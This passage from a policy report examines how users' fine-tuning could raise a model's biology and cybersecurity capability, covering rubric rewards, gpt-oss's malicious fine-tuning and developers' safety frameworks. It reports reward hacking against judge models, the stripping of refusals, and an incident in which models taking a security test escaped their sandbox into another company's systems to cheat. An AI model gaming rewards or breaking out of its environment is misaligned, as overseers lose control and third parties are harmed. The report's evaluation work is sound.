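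Scores on text-based tests can be a poor guide to practical ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. It also describes a randomised trial of 153 people in which novices with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, though they got slightly further on some intermediate steps. In another study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people using only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls practical ability the "missing link" in assessing this risk.

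A user with reference answers could probably raise a model's score on written biology questions enough to cross a threshold that the developer set on such a test, even though the real danger might barely change. A developer that bases an inability claim on text questions may therefore need a large *g* for the test score, even if it expects only a small gain in practical ability.

### Why experiments make slow graders

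OpenAI's sample job graded about 10,000 answers in 20 steps and took about four hours. For illustration, suppose that grading each answer instead required a two-week experiment, and that the user still wanted 20 successive rounds of 500 attempts.

- With unlimited laboratories working in parallel, each round takes two weeks, so the training takes 40 weeks. More laboratories wouldn't help, because the next round has to start from the updated model.
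- With room for 100 experiments at a time, each round takes five batches, or ten weeks. The training takes 200 weeks, nearly four years.

A user could shorten this by running fewer, larger rounds. With unlimited laboratories, one round of 10,000 experiments would take two weeks. But the model would then learn only from attempts by its untrained version, and this approach worked less well in the *DeepSeekMath* comparison. A few rounds might capture a useful part of the gain, but four rounds would still take eight weeks and 10,000 experiments, and a mistake in the set-up could waste all of them.

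### Rubrics and judging models

Rubrics offer a way to train on open-ended tasks without waiting for an experiment. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. Each criterion *j* has a weight $w_j$, and a judging model sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

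$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for advice on a sprained ankle has an essential criterion worth 1.0, an important one worth 0.7 and an optional one worth 0.3. An answer that meets the essential and optional criteria gets 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Giving the judge the whole rubric and having it choose a single score from 1 to 10 worked slightly better.

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, then tested them on another 1,000.

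| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement, judge with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement, judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement, rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement, rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

So reinforcement fine-tuning can beat supervised fine-tuning even when answers can't be checked exactly, and the user doesn't need doctors to write the rubrics. Expert knowledge still helps, since training with rubrics based on reference answers scored about 4 points higher than training with rubrics written without them. However, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may have come from learning which answers that model scores highly.

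The choice of judge greatly affects how much a model improves. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. Combining two judges, and ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed, raised the score to 0.364. A developer who tries one judge could therefore underestimate what a user would get with a better one. Users can also combine rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

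Judges agree less when they have only criteria to grade by. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models on each criterion. GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority on 92% to 93% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, where it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria. Mistakes that give undeserved credit do the most damage, because training makes the answers that receive it more common.

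### When the reward rises and the ability doesn't

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A model can raise its reward by improving its answers or by exploiting the judge's biases. Reward hacking occurs when training mostly exploits the biases, for example by making answers longer for a judge that favours length.

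Mahmoud and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as its grader. Three stronger models scored the same answers but took no part in the training. The training reward rose throughout, while the scores from the stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, the share that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Often a rejected criterion had two parts and the answer covered only one.

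*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the weaker judge simply being more generous wouldn't produce this pattern. A constant bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve rise while another falls.

Switching to a better grader, gpt-oss-120b, which any user with the hardware can run, solved much of the problem. The reward stayed close to the stronger models' scores, and the HealthBench score had reached 0.316 and was still improving when the run ended.

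This didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were also flawed. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The untrained model's answers were less complete, but more accurate and much more concise.

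Exact checks don't rule out reward hacking if the user adds another term to the reward. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics with a check of the final answer, and it scored 78.2% on a standard test. When they added a widely used reward based on answer length, the total reward kept rising while the answers shrank, and the model ended at 63.4%, below the 68.2% from supervised training.

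For most dangerous skills, reward hacking gives the public some protection, because it leaves an attacker with a model that only looks capable. Computer hacking is a partial exception, because cheating on a test can itself require real hacking skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

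### Whether skill carries over

A user may not need a grader for the dangerous task itself if practice on gradable tasks also improves performance on ungradable ones. There is some evidence for this. Training on mathematics helped Cheng and colleagues' model with a puzzle, and supervised training on mathematics helped Ren and colleagues' model with science questions. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on open-ended science questions, and the models also improved on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. This result shows transfer between formats more than between subjects, because the training questions covered the same fields as the test.

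Other results are less encouraging for the user. The mathematics-trained model in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* scored 29.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, while a version trained by SFT scored 34.3%. The two models differ by only about nine questions, which may be chance, but the result isn't a sign of strong transfer. Yu and colleagues also found that outcome rewards can teach shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on matrix puzzles is unlikely to help with chemistry.

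Thinking Machines suggests a reason why gains from training on other tasks might not transfer to biology. Much of the knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents work, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. In early experiments, removing such documents from pretraining lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge without harming unrelated abilities. The company admits that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer removed. A model might also look up the missing information. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser when training it on biology tasks, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

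None of these experiments measured whether gains on written questions carry over to laboratory work, which is the transfer that matters most. The closest evidence is the 153-person trial, which gives reason to doubt that a model's higher score on written questions would help a novice much. An experienced scientist could gain more, because they already have the manual skills and may only need better advice. Transfer within security seems more likely, since a model that learns to attack undefended systems has already learned much of what it would need to attack defended ones.

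### Automated laboratories

Robots could make experiments fast enough to serve as graders. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. A robotic laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and sent back the results. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to cut the production cost to 40% below the best earlier result.

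According to R&D World, the project took six months. At that rate, 10,000 gradings would take about seven weeks, far less than the 200 weeks in the illustration. But the rounds averaged about a month each, even though reactions of this kind can give results on the same day. Twenty rounds at that pace would take about 20 months.

GPT-5 also learned from the results by reading them, without any change to its weights. The project shows what a model can do with experimental feedback, but provides little evidence of what reinforcement fine-tuning would add. Training would probably help, since *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that general models chose better experiments after seeing earlier results, but that a system trained specifically to use such feedback did even better.

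The project was also a favourable case because it used a single protein that glows, so a machine could measure the yield from the light. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews automated laboratories and finds that they work only within narrow set-ups. In January 2026, the team behind A-Lab, one of the best-known automated laboratories, corrected its claims about how many new materials the lab had made. *LabEvolver* (2026) tested robotic laboratory agents on pouring measured amounts of liquid and adjusting a solution's acidity and conductivity.

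An attacker would also need access to a laboratory. A company that runs experiments for customers can see what they order and refuse, much as CSIS wants suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen the customer and the sequence. To avoid this scrutiny, the attacker would have to build a private robotic laboratory, whereas someone training a model to hack can do all the grading on rented computers.

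## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

A developer can measure *g* for a hazardous skill by doing the training itself. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this before the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, using the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The training raised biology scores substantially but barely changed security scores. Overall, the trained versions performed slightly below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be under its danger threshold.

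OpenAI calls that threshold "High" in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers didn't train gpt-oss for it. They thought the model was far from High in that area and had already been trained on so much programming and research work that more training would add little.

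### The adversary OpenAI imitated

The imagined adversary has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. It can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Money alone doesn't explain that last restriction. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, that costs $5.3 million to $6.3 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The adversary would also need the data, the know-how and enough money for failed experiments. A budget of $1 million would buy 16% to 19% of the original run's computing time, which is a lot for training two narrow skills. The researchers don't report how much computing time their runs used, so it's unclear whether they spent as much as the adversary could.

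METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the method before the release, notes a case missing from the threat model. A biology start-up could retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then build on.

### Biology: mostly refusals and browsing

The researchers first removed the model's refusals without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to research questions with a web browser, using public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks, and synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They added the protocol exercises because in early experiments the model was furthest behind experts at that skill.

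| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above |
| Fixing published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

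The first test shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, and much of its later gain came from ending the refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. An evaluator who tests a helpful-only variant with a good browser would already have counted much of that improvement in *s*. The gain from further training on biology, which belongs in *g*, was much smaller.

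SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. According to the model card, SecureBio also found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The researchers also tried taking the most common answer from many attempts at the multiple-choice questions, but this didn't raise the scores. They then considered whether an adversary could raise them by adding biology material to the model's pretraining, since OpenAI had roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which hadn't had that reduction, after removing refusals from both models. The two did about equally well on biology, so the researchers suggest that extra pretraining may not be an easy way to improve performance. This is weak evidence,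 because halving some datasets is a mild change and the two models differ in other ways. The researchers still list restoring the filtered documents as a possible source of further gains.

### Security: almost no gain

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at school, university and unclassified levels. The model had a browser and a terminal with standard security tools, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and held out the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it has to combine several steps to reach a goal.

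Training slightly improved performance on the professional challenges, but the improvement was within the confidence intervals. In the model card, the trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. The paper reports some successes with hints, while the model card reports none, possibly because the tested versions of gpt-oss differed slightly.

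The model card describes 30 trials per evaluation, too few for scores of zero to rule out occasional success. After 30 straight failures at one scenario, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. The model failed all five scenarios, so its success rate is unlikely to be that high on all of them. The score also doesn't show how far the model got before it failed.

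The researchers tried three other ways to raise the security scores:

- SFT on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3. They also had gpt-oss reword these attempts so that the examples were closer to its own writing. Neither version helped.
- Scaffolding in which the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best. This helped slightly.
- Repeated attempts at the whole challenge.

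None of these added more than four points in the main comparison or brought the model up to o3's level. With enough attempts, though, the score would keep rising. To estimate by how much, the researchers fitted this curve to the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model often repeating the same failure. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. This figure is rough, and a caption in the same paper says that even 50% would take hundreds of attempts. The researchers think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a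 live system.

### Did earlier training leave less to gain?

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the poor result in security. The two changes that helped most in biology helped little here, because the model had never refused the security tasks and rarely benefited from browsing. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already used extensive reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss to use tools and solve problems, so the researchers weren't surprised that a little more training on security didn't fix these habits.

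This explanation is plausible, and if it's right, it helps evaluators. The measured score *s* already reflects the training the developer has done, so less of the model's potential remains hidden in *g*, even if the sum *s* + *g* is no lower.

The estimate of 367 attempts suggests that gpt-oss still had a good deal to gain from training. If it can solve three-quarters of the professional challenges given enough attempts, it has plenty of rare successes that training could make more common, which is what reinforcement learning does best. Training could probably reduce the general failures too. Zhu and colleagues found that multi-turn reinforcement learning made agents better at recovering from mistakes, and giving up too early is a similar failure.

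Mantic later trained gpt-oss to forecast events and raised its score by 7 points, which also suggests that the model could still improve with further training. Mantic had roughly 10,000 questions, almost 40 times the number of security challenges OpenAI had. OpenAI's small training set may therefore explain its result just as well as the model's earlier training does. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to vary the number of challenges or repeat the training on a model that had received less reinforcement learning.

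Experiments on other models show larger gains in security:

| Experiment | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo | SFT of Qwen3 models on 486 successful attempts | Up to 11.6 points higher on security challenges |
| Linux privilege escalation | Reinforcement after SFT | From 76% to about 90% on new practice machines |
| Foundation AI's 8-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement after SFT | 6 to 10 points higher on three tests of security analysis |

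*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains from SFT, where OpenAI's attempt failed, but the two used very different teachers. The Qwen models in CTF-Dojo had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and learned from much larger models, while gpt-oss learned from a predecessor of a model only slightly better than itself. As with distillation in mathematics, a model gains little from a teacher that is barely better than it is. Some of the CTF-Dojo gain may also be less useful than it appears. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that the training kept any attempt that produced the right flag, without checking how the model found it.

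In the second experiment, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning worked well on one narrow task with an endless supply of generated practice machines. With further training, however, success on new machines fell to between 75% and 87% by step 1,000, depending on the reward, while success on the training scenarios stayed high. OpenAI sensibly guarded against this by using Cybench to decide when to stop training, and a competent attacker would do the same. The third result, from the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), concerns questions about weaknesses and attack techniques, which are much easier to train on than a working attack.

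All three started from models that were weaker or had less relevant training than gpt-oss, which fits OpenAI's explanation. They also had more suitable practice material or a better teacher. Most likely, earlier training did reduce the gain, but 264 challenges were too few to show how much.

### Limits and outside criticism

The researchers admit that they may not have brought out the model's full capabilities. Their dataset was small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they didn't use software that divides the work among several agents, an approach that had improved results elsewhere.

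Wallace and colleagues also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). This probably exaggerates gpt-oss's advance over its rivals, which makes the comparison a conservative test of the claim that the release added little. It doesn't affect whether the trained model crossed an absolute danger threshold. They warn that developers need to watch both how much each release adds and the absolute level of danger, since a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

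METR's review is the most detailed outside criticism, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't judge whether to release the model. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR first reviewed materials from tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained in the same way before it trained gpt-oss.

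In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a protocol test that had been overstating scores and added the training exercises on faulty protocols. METR counts 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, including 5 of the 6 most urgent. In the sixth of these, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't reveal them.

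Because of that omission, outsiders know roughly where the trained model scored but not the value of *T*, so they cannot check the safety margin. The comparison with o3 is only a partial substitute because, as METR notes, o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on protocol debugging. OpenAI had also begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks before the release. A model slightly worse than o3 may therefore have been only a little below the threshold.

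Even so, OpenAI did more than was usual at the time. The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, complained that Meta and DeepSeek had released open-weight models without visibly asking what malicious fine-tuning could do. A LessWrong commenter on the post argued that gpt-oss was unusually narrow, good at what standard benchmarks test but with poor knowledge of almost everything else. The model card gives this some support, since gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly and o4-mini answered 23.4%. A model with broader knowledge might have gained more from the same training.

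Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly, because the company kept the trained models, much of the data and its reinforcement software private.

### Applying the result to the models of 2026

The general lesson about refusals and tools should still hold, and may matter more for larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. This exposed more dangerous capability in larger models. OpenAI's experimental design is also worth copying. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test, although Thinking Machines trained Inkling only for compliance in its own test.

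The comparison with o3 is out of date. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High for cyber risk, and that Astra might reach the level above. Open-weight models have improved too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. If the length of security tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it grew about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026.

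The tiny gain in cybersecurity is the result a developer should be most reluctant to assume for another model. In 2025, gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time and tools poorly, which training on security puzzles could do little to fix. An agent that manages them well is more likely to fail for lack of security skill, which such training does improve. Once a model can occasionally complete the cyber ranges, they can also be used for training.

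## What safety frameworks and official rules ask evaluators to assume

OpenAI trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, following guidance in its own safety policy. Most large AI developers now publish such a policy, usually called a safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities they test for and explains what they will do if a model has one. METR counts twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Governments and industry bodies have added codes, guidance and some laws.

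Safety frameworks and official rules generally call for serious efforts to elicit a model's capabilities. Several mention fine-tuning, but few single out reinforcement fine-tuning, and none quantifies how much a user's later training could add to those capabilities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording on elicitation has also become looser over time.

### OpenAI's exception for closed models

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators try to approximate the full capability an adversary could extract. They use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They also adjust their effort to the access users will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

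This clearly covers gpt-oss, but it covers a hosted training service less clearly, because customers can train the model but OpenAI keeps the weights. Under another clause, enabling fine-tuning on an existing model can require a new assessment, but only if it makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles unclear cases. It could decide, without anyone having measured what fine-tuning adds, that it adds too little to matter.

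A footnote makes the same assumption about models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes. If the original model was below the High threshold, the fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a model that has learned a house style, but if a model was trained on security exercises, only new security tests would show whether its capability has increased that much.

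The December 2023 draft was stricter. In it, OpenAI (2023) planned to test versions of each model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, whether or not it meant to release the weights. The 2025 change is reasonable, since users can't benefit from training they have no way to do. But OpenAI also lost a measurement of *g* that it could have used when deciding whether to open a training service, or if someone stole the weights.

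The adversary's resources depend on the risk. Under the High threshold for biology, the adversary is a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, but that novice could download a version of the model that professionals had trained. The framework doesn't specify whether evaluators should imitate the person who uses the model or the best-equipped person who might train it for that user.

OpenAI accepts that any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promises to account for this uncertainty but doesn't say how large an allowance it makes.

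OpenAI's framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI was still judging its Astra model by the existing wording.

The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules, deals more directly with later changes to a model. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the company will update its risk report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because capabilities "materially change through further post-training". The text doesn't specify whose post-training, but it most naturally means OpenAI's own, since a customer's private version is a different model and the company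 may not have tested it.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

Two other promises in the document are more useful for inability claims. OpenAI will record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail, and training by customers is an obvious one to list. It will also apply safety margins, as it did when it treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a reasonable way to handle an unknown *g* when the score is close to the threshold, but the evaluator has to suspect that *g* might be large.

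### Anthropic's move away from fixed rules

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before the next threshold, so that a model could scale up considerably between tests without becoming dangerous unnoticed. For a model that took as much computing time to train as gpt-oss-120b, 1% is 21,000 H100 hours, worth $52,500 to $63,000. OpenRSI allows almost exactly that amount for its reinforcement run on a 122-billion-parameter model, so 1% would have been enough for a serious trial of reinforcement fine-tuning.

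In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements. Evaluators had to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and estimate informally how further research would affect the results. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version of this kind, lists fine-tuning among the resources a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic also committed to a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

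Anthropic's reasons were that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how big the buffer should be. The second reason is hard to dispute. The company had also struggled to follow the old rules. Its public history of the policy includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). In one area, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

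Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has no rule about how to elicit capabilities and no requirement to try fine-tuning. It relies instead on Anthropic publishing a Risk Report, with its test results and reasoning, every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. New training by a customer doesn't trigger a Risk Report or an extra analysis.

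The policy treats modified models as a security problem. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry show that threat actors couldn't cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. The policy is unusually specific about these actors' resources. For novel biological weapons, it describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. If such a team had the weights, it could pay for any of the narrow training runs priced earlier, and for some of the large ones.

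The new approach may produce better explanations, because Anthropic has to argue its case instead of following a set format. Outsiders can still object when an assessment ignores reinforcement training, but they can no longer show that the omission breaks a commitment the company made.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind also treated fine-tuning as a reason to test again. The company aimed to retest after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

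Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has evaluators add scaffolding and "other augmentations" to the model, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Reinforcement fine-tuning would count as an augmentation, but an evaluator who added only a web browser could also claim to have followed the text. After a model's first release, a later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

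Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the additional capability levels and stricter security standard, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

Meta's case is important because the company released open-weight models for years. Its 2025 framework required evaluators to consider how Meta planned to release the model, and to equip the test version with tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use. The framework emphasized what already existed at the time of testing, which is a weak guide to what people will do with weights they can keep forever. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 framework in April 2026 and covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity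 and loss of control.

xAI's August 2025 framework depends much more on refusals. One of its main limits is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That is a limit on behaviour, so it can't support an inability claim.

### The EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

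Signatories to the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation and match what realistic attackers could do. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one technique, alongside scaffolding, tools and extra computation. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for incomplete elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. None of the other official texts comes closer to requiring an allowance for *g*. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, and an evaluator could meet the requirement with a single sentence about uncertainty.

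The standard for compliance may also be low. METR (2025) wrote a template for companies based mainly on this chapter, but warned that it didn't believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a downstream user who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version and take on a provider's legal duties for the changes. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

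A typical customer is far from that threshold, as OpenAI's sample job of 33.8 million tokens shows. If the customer ran this job on gpt-oss-120b, each token would use 5.1 billion parameters.

1. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. The job therefore needs 8 × 5.1 billion × 33.8 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
2. The original training took 2.1 million H100 hours. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the total was 3 × 10²⁴.
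3. A third of that is 10²⁴, so the customer could run the job about 700,000 times before reaching the line.

One pass through Mantic's forecasting questions would equal about eight of these jobs, if the answers were equally long. A run can therefore be useful even if it is tiny by the Commission's measure.

Larger runs are easier to compare in chip hours. A third of gpt-oss-120b's original training time is 700,000 H100 hours, which would cost $1.75 million to $2.1 million.

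| Run | H100 hours | Share of the EU limit for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample job | About 1, at the efficiency assumed above | 0.0001% |
| OpenRSI's allowance | 20,864 | 3% |
| $1 million of rented time | 333,000 to 400,000 | 48% to 57% |
| Main reinforcement run for Inkling 2 Small | 442,000, counting its newer chips as H100s | 63% |

An attacker could spend a million dollars fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b and stay below the limit. The limit is also higher for models trained with more computing power, which are often more capable.

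If modifiers neither know nor can estimate how much computing power the original model used, they instead compare their run with a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The lower threshold is only about 23,000 H100 hours, or $58,000 to $69,000. OpenRSI's full allowance would reach 90% of it. A start-up doing a large agent run on a mid-sized open-weight model could therefore exceed the lower threshold, while an ordinary customer of a hosted service would use far less computing power.

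The test is a reasonable way to spare small businesses paperwork meant for companies that train large models, but it's poor at finding dangerous modifications because it measures the size of the training run, not what the model learned. If a customer's training run stays below the threshold, the legal duties remain with the original developer, who may never see the modified model.

### Guidance and law elsewhere

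California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, and must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. The law doesn't require anyone to test what a user's training could achieve.

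US federal guidance is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The draft advises developers to consider how threat actors could modify a model, including by fine-tuning it. Later training is therefore part of the assessment, but developers still have to choose which threat actors to imitate and how much to spend.

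The UK AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is designed to test whether one elicitation method works better than another. An evaluator could use it to compare prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same model. This would produce much better evidence than a policy that only requires "fine-tuning", but the protocol is a research method that no developer has to follow.

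The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a report on capability assessments in 2025. The report treats fine-tuning as one of several ways to bring out a model's abilities. It describes good practice among the Forum's members, which is useful to an evaluator planning a test, but it doesn't require anyone to run one.

### What the evaluator has to decide

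The table compares the main commitments. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it uses the 2025 wording on elicitation.

| Text | Must the evaluator consider later training by others? | Term used | Whose resources? | What triggers a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Yes for released weights, less clearly for hosted training | Fine-tuning | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in capability, or a change such as enabling fine-tuning |
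| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Only through general safety margins | Post-training | Not specified | A material change in capability, plus a check every six months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule, but it discusses stolen and modified weights | Modification | From people with basic technical training to a team with millions of dollars | A significantly more capable model, plus a report every three to six months |
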